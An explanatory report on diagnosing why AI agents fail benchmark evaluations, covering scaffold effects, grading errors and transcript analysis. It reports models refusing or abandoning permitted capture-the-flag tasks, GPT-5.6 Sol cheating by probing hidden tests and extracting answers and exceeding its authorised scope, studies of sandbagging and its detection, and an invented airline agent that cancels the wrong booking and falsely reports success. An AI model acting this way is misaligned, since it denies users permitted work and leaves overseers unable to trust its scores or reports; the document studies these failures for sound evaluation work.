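The procedure depends on putting each failure in the right class. METR's *Resources*, the page that introduced the guidelines, warns that the estimate of a model's capability may be too low if evaluators misclassify some failures, and too high if they treat real failures as spurious. When METR wrote the guidelines, it hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three classes behave as expected, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". They are still a useful way to organise a diagnosis,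 but calling a failure "spurious" is a prediction that an easy fix would work, which evaluators have to test by trying the fix.

### CORE-Bench Hard: 42%, 78% and 95%

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code from a published scientific paper. The agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard used its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, to test Claude Opus 4.5 and reported a score of 42%. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in a different scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code, which is made for programming work, and it scored 78%. The team confirmed his results in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

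Carlini had also found grading errors. The grader had rejected some correct answers over tiny rounding differences and, on other tasks, had rejected answers based on a reasonable reading of the task. The team marked eight such tasks as correct by hand and removed a ninth, which needed a dataset no longer online. The score rose to about 95%.

The percentages on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard are consistent with 19 passes out of 45 tasks in the old scaffold and 35 out of 45 in Claude Code, then 42 out of 44 after the corrections. The last count requires only seven new passes, although the team regraded eight tasks. The new scaffold added 36 percentage points and the corrections added 18, so the scaffold seems to account for two thirds of the gain.

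That split depends on the order of the changes, however. The leaderboard gives a corrected score only for the run in Claude Code, and CORE-Agent may have lost passes to the same grading errors. If it lost none, its corrected score would be 19 out of 44, or 43%. If it answered all eight regraded tasks correctly, its corrected score would be 27 out of 44, or 61%. With correct grading, then, the change of scaffold raised the score by between 34 and 52 points, which is most of the gain in either case.

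It would be easy to conclude that Claude Code is simply the better scaffold, but the other models complicate this.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, but by only four tasks, and each figure comes from one run, so the difference may be chance. The 16-task gain for Opus 4.5 is much too large to dismiss as chance.

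The team doesn't know what caused the gain. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. If the instructions were the problem, deleting them from CORE-Agent should recover much of the gain, whereas tuning would favour Claude Code whatever CORE-Agent's prompt contained.

### ARC-AGI-3: reasoning errors or lost memory?

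ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

The foundation that runs the benchmark looked for the reason in 160 replays and reasoning traces. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, it described three common errors:

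- The models noticed what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In one game, Opus saw that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, yet never worked out that it should turn the container before pouring.
- They mistook an unfamiliar game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout.
- They completed a level without understanding why they had succeeded, and took a false theory into the next one.

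To find these errors, ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game and had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. People then checked the findings. This method is good at finding where the reasoning went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model reasoned badly because of its own limits or because it had lost its earlier thoughts. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is also weaker because the model didn't return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize analysed other runs, made in a mode that asked for more explicit explanations.

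In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) proposed a different cause for the low score of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, ARC Prize's scaffold (which it calls a harness) discarded Sol's private reasoning but left its past moves and some brief notes visible. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. In the replays, Sol spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

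OpenAI changed both features by keeping the reasoning and using compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting its start. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in blaming somebody else's scaffold, but a specific change followed by a better result is the right kind of evidence. OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

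*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, reported an even larger difference between two set-ups. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
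|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Those two best scores come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at "max" to about 80 at "low". Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. One guess is that it put more of its thinking into the notes when it had no private reasoning, and so kept more of it.

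These results are for Astra, while ARC Prize's explanation in the spring was about GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The results therefore don't prove that ARC Prize was wrong, or that the older models had reasoned well but forgotten everything. OpenAI's experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it reran only Sol. A model can score well in the Standard harness, since Astra reached 62.7% in it. The older models presumably had limitations of their own, in addition to any the scaffold imposed.

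The later results make the spring explanation less secure. A model that can't see its earlier reasoning might well complete a level and fail to apply what it learned to the next. Deleted moves probably didn't cause Opus's failure to connect the rotating with the pouring, because that failure came within its first six actions, when the history would still have been short. Lost reasoning could have contributed even there if the scaffold dropped Opus's reasoning as it did Sol's. To find out, someone would have to run GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 again with their reasoning preserved.

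### When a new scaffold doesn't help

A better scaffold helped in these two cases, but METR found in February 2026 that it would not make most failed agents succeed. METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, would improve its measurements of time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

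METR normally uses two general scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and has other copies of the model rate them. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold would score higher. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

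METR read transcripts from tasks where the new scaffolds had done much worse than the old ones, because a faulty installation could have hidden an advantage. Some correct answers had failed because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. In its 2024 guidelines, METR recommended a broader check, in which evaluators read every run that fell short of the best score and write down why. METR also worried that Opus 4.5 needed more tokens in Claude Code, so it raised the token budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

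The transcripts suggest why products that work well for programmers might have no advantage here. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept to its original plan after finding that the solution was poor. In normal use, a person supervises these products and can step in when this happens.

Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from Claude Code on one set of tasks and apparently nothing on another. The tasks differed, but so did the scaffolds that Claude Code replaced. CORE-Agent may have limited Opus 4.5 in a way that ReAct didn't. A scaffold's reputation therefore gives evaluators little help in working out whether a different scaffold caused a problem in a failed run.

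*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison in November. It tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Among the 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 4.0% came from particular pairings of model and scaffold, along with chance.

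Those percentages depend heavily on which models are tested. The weakest model averaged 18.8% and the strongest 62.5%, so the differences between models were bound to dominate. Among the five best models, the model's share falls to 65.6% and the scaffold's rises to 16.5%. The order of the top models can also reverse between scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in a scaffold called Pi but trailed it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. Neither model did best in its own developer's scaffold, though. Astra's highest score came in Pi and Fable's in Hermes, and neither company makes either of those scaffolds.

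A pairing's average score also doesn't show how many of its runs failed completely. In four of the 59 pairings, 10% to 19% of runs left no files, so they failed every requirement of the task. Evaluators can recalculate the score without those runs to see how much of a low score they could explain.

| Model and scaffold | Pass rate | Runs that left no files | Pass rate without those runs | Model's average across scaffolds |
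|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full in Claude Code | 38.1% | 18.9% | 47.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon in Pi | 54.6% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 58.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Claude Code | 53.2% | 1.0% | 53.7% | 61.4% |

Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, and GPT-6.1 Sol both did unusually badly in the same scaffold. Missing files can account for nearly all of Muse Wonder Full's shortfall but almost none of GPT-6.1 Sol's. This calculation is rough because the runs without files may have been on harder tasks. It also doesn't show whether the scaffold lost the work or the model stopped before saving any.

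The scaffold can also affect a score through the rubric. In the restaurant task, the agent had to name the files that supported its choice. Sol failed only that requirement in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored the results without the requirements to name sources and handle outdated information properly, Codex rose from fourth to first among the scaffolds and OpenClaw fell from first to fourth. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, so they deserve credit for publishing this result.

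### Does the score belong to the model?

When OpenAI released Astra, many news reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW had made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where Sol had scored 7.8%. That is still a large improvement, but the news reports had credited the model with the harness's contribution too.

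ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models from different developers under the same minimal conditions. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the test, and a model that relies on special memory features has a weakness that the score should reflect.

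OpenAI replies that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, and recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that advice, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team came to a similar view. The team had built shared scaffolds on the assumption that models were largely interchangeable within them, and the CORE-Bench result made it doubt that. A shared scaffold gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions may suit some models much better than others.

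On its *Terminal-Bench* page, the research organisation Epoch AI avoids choosing between the two views by reporting a separate score for each combination of model and scaffold. This seems the most defensible practice, since every agent score depends on both. A model that scores below another in a shared scaffold may still have the ability being tested, as Sol's improvement shows.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, clearly labelled. However, it can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so an evaluator who switches to that harness may get a better score but have less evidence for explaining the runs that still fail.

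## Checking for refusal, giving up, cheating and deliberate underperformance

An agent can fail without making a real attempt, even when the task is sound and the set-up works. It may decline the task, stop trying partway through, break the rules and lose credit, or deliberately score low, which evaluators call sandbagging.

| Behaviour | Evidence for it | What else could explain the evidence |
|---|---|---|
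| Declining | Messages refusing the work, or a usage-policy warning | The warning may come from the provider's filter and not from the model |
| Giving up | Tool calls stop while much of the budget remains | The agent may be right that it has no way forward |
| Cheating | The agent exploits a bug or uses a forbidden method | The instructions may not have ruled the method out |
| Sandbagging | Reasoning about scoring low, or scores that fall when a high score has a cost | The agent may have made ordinary mistakes |

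### Refusals in the UK Institute's transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute looked for refusal and giving up in a study of nine models and 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to find a piece of text (the flag) hidden in a computer system. Each model attempted each task ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The Institute anonymised the models as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with a letter for each developer and the highest number for its newest model. A4 and B5 each solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

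The agents could submit any number of flags through a "submit" tool. If a message contained no tool call, the scaffold prompted the model to continue. A run ended only when the agent found the flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens, so an agent couldn't end the run by refusing.

Runs with fewer than 100 messages were mostly successes, but about 30% of B4's transcripts ran to around 800 messages. In these long transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which B4 typically entered in the submit tool as if they were flags. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

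The Institute calls these outright refusals "hard refusals". In a "soft refusal", the agent makes some attempt and then stops engaging. A1, B2 and B3 did this by declaring a task impossible, asking the user for help or telling the user what to do next, despite the system prompt's instruction to work without user input. B2 ended one message with "Thank you for your participation, and goodbye!"

Soft refusals showed up in the tool-call rate, the share of a model's messages that include a tool call. It should be close to 100% in this scaffold, but it was below 75% for B1, B2 and B3. Message length was another clue, with a median of nearly 1,000 characters for A1, B2 and B3 and 100 or fewer for the other models. Those three models tended to stop calling tools where their long messages appeared.

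The tool-call rate did not reveal B4's refusals, because the refusals were themselves tool calls. The Institute had to look at which tools B4 used. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 hardly used Bash or Python, which it would have needed for the work.

Keyword searches of all the transcripts then found one stock refusal sentence in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's. But such a search counts a transcript with one refusal the same as a transcript with hundreds. When the Institute had a language model label individual messages in a smaller sample, the model found almost no refusals by B5. B5 may usually have refused once and then carried on, or the sample may have missed the runs in which it refused. An evaluator still has to read what the agent did after a keyword match.

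### What the refusals did to the results

The Institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted. It counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so how much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks.

Suppose B4 would solve a certain task in 10% of genuine attempts. With ten genuine attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving the task at least once. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, the chance falls to 52%:

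1 − (1 − 0.7 × 0.1)^10 ≈ 0.52.

But if it always refuses that task, the chance is zero. The Institute wrote that B4 "didn't attempt a third of our tasks", which suggests that the refusals were concentrated on particular tasks, although the Institute's 30% figure counts attempts rather than tasks. If the refusals were concentrated in this way, B4's score doesn't measure its ability on those tasks, and more attempts with the same prompt wouldn't have helped.

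B5's 55% may also be too low because of the policy warnings. A4's result may be too low because A4, like A3, barely used its reasoning mode, even though the Institute had set the reasoning level to "high".

It is less clear that giving up lowered the other models' scores, because an agent may stop trying when it is already stuck. All nine models had failed the ten tasks on which the Institute compared message length with tool use, so persisting might not have helped on those tasks.

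The Institute acknowledges that it couldn't establish whether the models would have solved more tasks without the refusals and tool-use problems, although it thought B4 might have done much better. It also couldn't tell which problems another prompt, another scaffold or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) would fix. It had no fixed protocol for reading transcripts by hand, and its language-model labelling covered only some of the transcripts and left out the models' private reasoning.

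Evaluators can rule out refusal by testing a version of the model without the safeguards that cause it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a later test in which the Institute did this with OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol's failures are better evidence of inability than B4's because refusal is a less likely cause. The Institute still treats the results as a minimum, since the test may not have brought out all of the models' abilities, even without safeguards.

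### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

Cheating creates a different scoring problem, because the grader may pass a run before anyone notices the cheating. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June while measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon before the model's release. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold.

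METR normally counts cheating runs as failures. It also calculated the result in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each treatment makes a different assumption about what Sol would have done if it had followed the rules. Suppose an agent makes n runs at a task, passes h of them honestly and cheats in c of them. If it could have passed a share r of the cheating runs honestly, its honest pass rate would be

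(h + rc) / n.

Counting cheating as failure sets r to 0, as if the agent could never have solved the task honestly in the runs where it cheated. Counting it as success sets r to 1, as if the agent always could have. Discarding those runs gives h / (n − c), as if the agent would have passed them honestly as often as it passed the others.

If an agent passes three runs honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four, its pass rate is 30% when the cheating runs count as failures, 70% when they count as passes and 50% when they are discarded. Discarding them is only right if the agent is equally likely to cheat whether or not it can do the task. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding removes runs it would have failed and so overstates its ability. After METR discarded Sol's cheating runs, it also had no data for several informative long tasks.

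None of these treatments corrects for cheating that METR failed to detect, which would raise all three estimates.

The estimates for Sol are so far apart partly because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer, and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The usual method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The version of the task suite METR used for Sol has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. If an agent passes most of them, the curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range of the tasks, and METR has to extend it. Changing a few runs from fail to pass can then move the crossing point by hundreds of hours.

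METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied, and judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should reduce the need to extend the curve, but evaluators will still have to decide how to score an agent that cheats.

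### Would the agent have passed honestly?

METR's usual rule is reasonable if the score is meant to measure what an agent achieves within the rules. It doesn't justify the claim that the agent couldn't have solved the task honestly. An agent may cheat because it can't find an honest solution, or because the shortcut takes fewer steps.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is consistent with Sol cheating when it is stuck, but the test used only tasks on which a model was likely to get stuck, so it can't show whether Sol would cheat less on tasks it can do.

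Before deciding, the evaluator should check that the method was against the rules. If the instructions allowed it, the agent may deserve its pass. METR had already changed or removed some tasks because their descriptions were confusing or they were easy to exploit. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that when METR rates more serious incidents, it asks how far the agent *knowingly* exceeded its limits and what it did to hide this. The same questions are useful here, since an agent that conceals its method probably didn't just misread the instructions.

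If the agent did cheat, the next step is to explicitly forbid the shortcut, or remove it, and run the task again. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating. Passing the second run without cheating would show that the agent had the ability, while failing it without cheating would be much stronger evidence that the agent lacks the ability than the original run was.

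The scoring rule can also change which model looks best. On CheatBench, the Center's benchmark, the cheating rate was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. If cheating counts as failure, a model like Grok will lose many more passes, even if both models could have done the work honestly.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is the hardest of the four behaviours to establish, because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. Researchers have observed it in experiments. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites van der Weij and colleagues, who showed that leading models can follow instructions to do badly on selected tests, and Meinke and colleagues, who found in 2024 that some models underperformed strategically without being told to. Researchers have also seen models write out reasoning about scoring low before they answer.

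Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, by changing the incentive while keeping the questions the same. *Propensities Please* (2026) does this with data-analysis questions. In one condition, the model receives a note saying that it has answered ten questions correctly and that models with more than ten correct answers will have some of their capabilities removed. A wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if another language model reads the transcript, including the reasoning, and judges that the mistake was deliberate. The system prompt in this experiment instructs the model to underperform covertly, so the results can't be used to measure how often models would do so without being told.

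Evaluators can also give the model a little help or training. A handful of worked examples is too little to teach a difficult skill, so if the model goes from failing consistently to succeeding consistently, it probably had the skill already. Tice and colleagues recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model instead. A sudden improvement is better evidence that the model had the ability than that it underperformed deliberately, because the examples may only have shown it what format the answer should take.

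A test from clinical psychology, where patients sometimes exaggerate their difficulties, aims to detect the intent to underperform. Someone who guesses at 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 12 or fewer right is only about one in a thousand, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, small language models told to underperform didn't score clearly below chance, so the test missed them. The test would be of little use for most agent tasks anyway, because an agent that guesses at a task such as writing software has almost no chance of success and so can't score noticeably below chance.

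Reading the model's reasoning is more practical when the developer provides it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI reviewer to search GPT-5's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, and the answers increased METR's confidence.

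But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there, because models don't always mention what might be influencing them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI warned in its documentation that this could mean Sol was less aware of the tests or was aware but didn't say so.

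To test their methods, researchers need models whose behaviour they already know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, training some to underperform on certain tests and others to serve as decoys. Another team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) calls detection methods "underdeveloped" and notes that methods based on accuracy alone failed in a 2025 study.

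A rough calculation shows how little a negative finding may change. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and uses a check that catches half of all sandbagging models and never accuses an honest one. If the check finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5%.

Nobody knows the real detection rate for models that underperform without training or instructions to do so.

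Evaluators would be just as wrong to suspect sandbagging whenever a score disappoints. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had done slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests and slightly better on others. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that Astra had recognised the tests and was "effectively sandbagging", consciously or not. His suspicion has some support, because OpenAI had seen more signs that this model recognised when it was being tested.

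A slight drop may also be due to chance. Refusals could have lowered the score too, if the tested version included OpenAI's change to when the model refuses high-risk requests. Among outside evaluators, one group found large improvements, another found both gains and losses, and two experts thought Astra was weak at coming up with biological threats. Either sandbagging on some tests or uneven improvement in the model's skills could produce these results. Evaluators could start by checking the biology transcripts for refusals, which would take little effort. If they found none, they could train the model briefly on similar questions and repeat the tests.

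## Finding the step where the run went wrong

If the verdict is correct, the set-up was fair and the agent was trying, the agent probably failed because it made a mistake. The mistake can be hard to find because a transcript may run to hundreds of steps and the consequences may appear long after the mistake. For example, an agent that misreads a request at step 3 may not get an error message until step 30.

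An evaluator with a thousand failed runs usually wants to know which kinds of mistake are common, while someone repairing an agent wants to find the exact step that made a particular run fail. Language models can help with both, but they are much better at recognising a kind of behaviour than at identifying the step that caused the failure.

### Reading transcripts at scale

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for reading transcripts: choose the question, confirm that the record is complete, get labels that people have checked, and relate the labels to outcomes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed procedure, in which evaluators define a purpose, build a database of transcripts, explore it, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is any automated method of detecting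 a pattern in transcripts, from a keyword search to a language model with a rubric.

The question determines which scanner errors matter. If evaluators want to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, they can tolerate false alarms, because the event is rare and easy to confirm by hand, but the scanner must not miss a case. If they want to know how much a behaviour contributes to failure, both false alarms and misses will bias the answer. The question also has to be specific. A scanner is little help in answering "Why did the agent fail?", but it can check whether a tool was missing by searching for "command not found".

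The transcripts must contain the information needed to answer the evaluator's question. For example, a judge can't decide whether an agent broke the rules if the transcript doesn't include the rules. Dubois and colleagues suggest removing incomplete runs from the database, but an evaluator studying failures should first find out why those runs are incomplete.

Next, someone has to read transcripts. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a mix of passes and failures, along with tasks whose results vary between attempts, runs that came close to a limit, and suspiciously short successes. Evaluators can cover more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some. When a moment looks suspicious, reading the five turns before and after it may be more useful than reading the whole transcript.

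This reading helps evaluators turn a broad question into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour. Several precautions make a language model more reliable at applying it:

- The prompt should mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends, because models sometimes continue the task instead of grading it.
- The model should explain its answer before giving a grade and cite the relevant passage, because models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.
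- An "other" category gives the model somewhere to put behaviour that the rubric's author didn't expect.

People then label a sample of transcripts without seeing the scanner's answers. Preferably, these are transcripts that weren't used to refine the rubric. The sample should include some that the scanner didn't flag, so that people can find what it missed.

Dubois and colleagues ran 40 hacking tasks ten times each, and the scores were lower than expected. They looked for refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found some but missed others, because the models worded them differently. They therefore wrote a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In a check on 400 samples, a scanner using the rubric chose the right category 99.0% of the time.

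While reviewing those results, they noticed that some models had abandoned tasks by calling them unsolvable. The rubric hadn't included this, so they added it to the definition of an indirect refusal. The 99.0% showed that the scanner applied the rubric much as the researcher did, but not whether the rubric covered every kind of refusal.

The last principle is to compare the labels with the outcomes. Suppose a scanner finds that the agent skipped a final check in 60 of 200 runs. If 15 of those 60 runs passed (25%) and 70 of the other 140 passed (50%), the risk ratio is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5, meaning the agent succeeded half as often when it skipped the check. But it may have skipped the check mostly on long tasks, which it would have failed anyway. Kirgis and colleagues advise controlling for differences between tasks and models, and making no causal claim without an experiment. They also suggest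 checking whether a supposed cause of failure turns up more often in successful runs, which may mean the rubric is wrong.

### Can a language model judge the transcripts?

Using language models as judges may bring back the problem that log analysis was supposed to solve. Evaluators read transcripts because a benchmark's grader can be wrong, but a model that reads the transcripts for them can also be wrong. Someone then has to check the model's judgments, then check that check, and so on. Kirgis and colleagues raise this objection themselves and add that repeatedly reading very long transcripts is expensive. The money might be better spent on more runs or more tasks.

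They reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a limited piece of text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. They also think reading a few transcripts closely is more useful than doing more runs.

This reply is convincing when the question is narrow. People can check a sample of the labels, which stops the regress for practical purposes, and the refusal scanner did very well in such a check. The reply is less convincing when the judge has to work out what the agent should have done, which is often necessary to find the step that caused a failure. The judge then needs some of the skill that the agent may have lacked.

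### Planning, execution and verification

Evaluators often sort failures into classes before looking for the exact step where a run went wrong. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a widely used scheme for systems of several cooperating agents. Its three classes are faults in how the system or task is specified, poor coordination between the agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

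Dong and colleagues adapted MAST to single computer-use agents. They removed the categories that require several agents and reinterpreted communication breakdowns as information an agent loses between its own steps. They also gave more weight to operating the interface and checking the result. After setting aside the wrong verdicts and unclear cases in their July 2026 audit, they classified the 122 genuine failures.

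| Class | What the agent did | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: 43 (35.2%) | Kept planning without finding an alternative | 20 |
| | Violated the task's specification | 18 |
| | Relied on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 |
| Execution: 17 (13.9%) | Chose the wrong place or control on the screen | 9 |
| | Used a tool wrongly or tried an unavailable action | 6 |
| | Lost information from an earlier step | 2 |
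| Verification: 48 (39.3%) | Repeated an action that changed nothing | 36 |
| | Stopped too early | 8 |
| | Checked wrongly or not at all | 4 |
| Outside these classes | | 6 |
| Ambiguous | | 8 |

In one of the verification failures, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page went on showing "No Results".

Dong and colleagues classify each failed run by the earliest fault that caused the failure, even if a later symptom is easier to see. Without that rule, an agent that chose an impossible plan and then clicked the same button 27 times could belong to two classes. The judge must still decide why the agent repeated itself. Repetition counts as a planning failure if the agent couldn't find another strategy, and as a verification failure if it had a workable plan but didn't notice that its action had no effect.

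That decision affects 56 of the 122 failures. Moving only three runs from verification to planning would make planning the largest class, with 46 failures to verification's 45. The two language models that labelled the runs also had an agreement score of 0.71 on whether a verdict was right but only 0.41 on the diagnosis, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The audit is therefore poor evidence that verification fails more often than planning, but better evidence that execution errors were less common than either, because that gap is much larger.

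Evaluators could look for the most common fault without a model judge, using a simple program that flags places where an agent repeats an action and the screen stays the same. Dong and colleagues suggest this method but haven't tested it, and they warn that it could wrongly flag a slow-loading page as a failure.

### The decisive error

To measure how well a judge finds the step that caused a failure, researchers must first define that step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

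Let τ be the transcript of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. (The definition covers systems of several agents, but with a single agent i is always the same.) Replace the mistake with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones accordingly. Call the result τ^(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

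If a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

In an invented example, a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel her trip to Rome. She has two bookings, A to Oslo and B to Rome, and the airline can't restore a cancelled booking.

1. The agent looks up the customer but mistypes her number, and the tool returns an error.
2. The agent corrects the number and receives the codes of the two bookings.
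3. Without opening either booking, the agent writes that A is the trip to Rome.
4. The agent cancels A.
5. The agent tells the customer that it has cancelled her trip to Rome.

The typing error at step 1 isn't decisive, because the agent recovered from it and would have cancelled the wrong booking even without it. The error at step 3 is decisive, because the agent would presumably have cancelled B if it had opened both bookings. The error at step 4 is also decisive, because the agent could still have checked A before cancelling it. The false message at step 5 isn't decisive, because correcting it wouldn't bring back the trip to Oslo. Of the two decisive errors, the rule selects the one at step 3.

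The typing error at step 1 is hard to rule out as the decisive mistake, because Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". If that means making every later action correct, then fixing step 1 would also lead to success, and the earliest mistake in any run would be decisive, however trivial. To exclude step 1, the evaluator has to work out what this particular agent would have done next, which they can't do just by reading the run. The people who labelled the data used their judgement and looked for the most serious mistakes.

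*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses a stricter test. It looks for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer reach the goal. In the example, that is step 4. Both answers are useful, because step 3 is what a developer would want to fix and step 4 is the last point at which a safeguard could have prevented the harm. But a judge that names step 4 gets no credit if the label is step 3.

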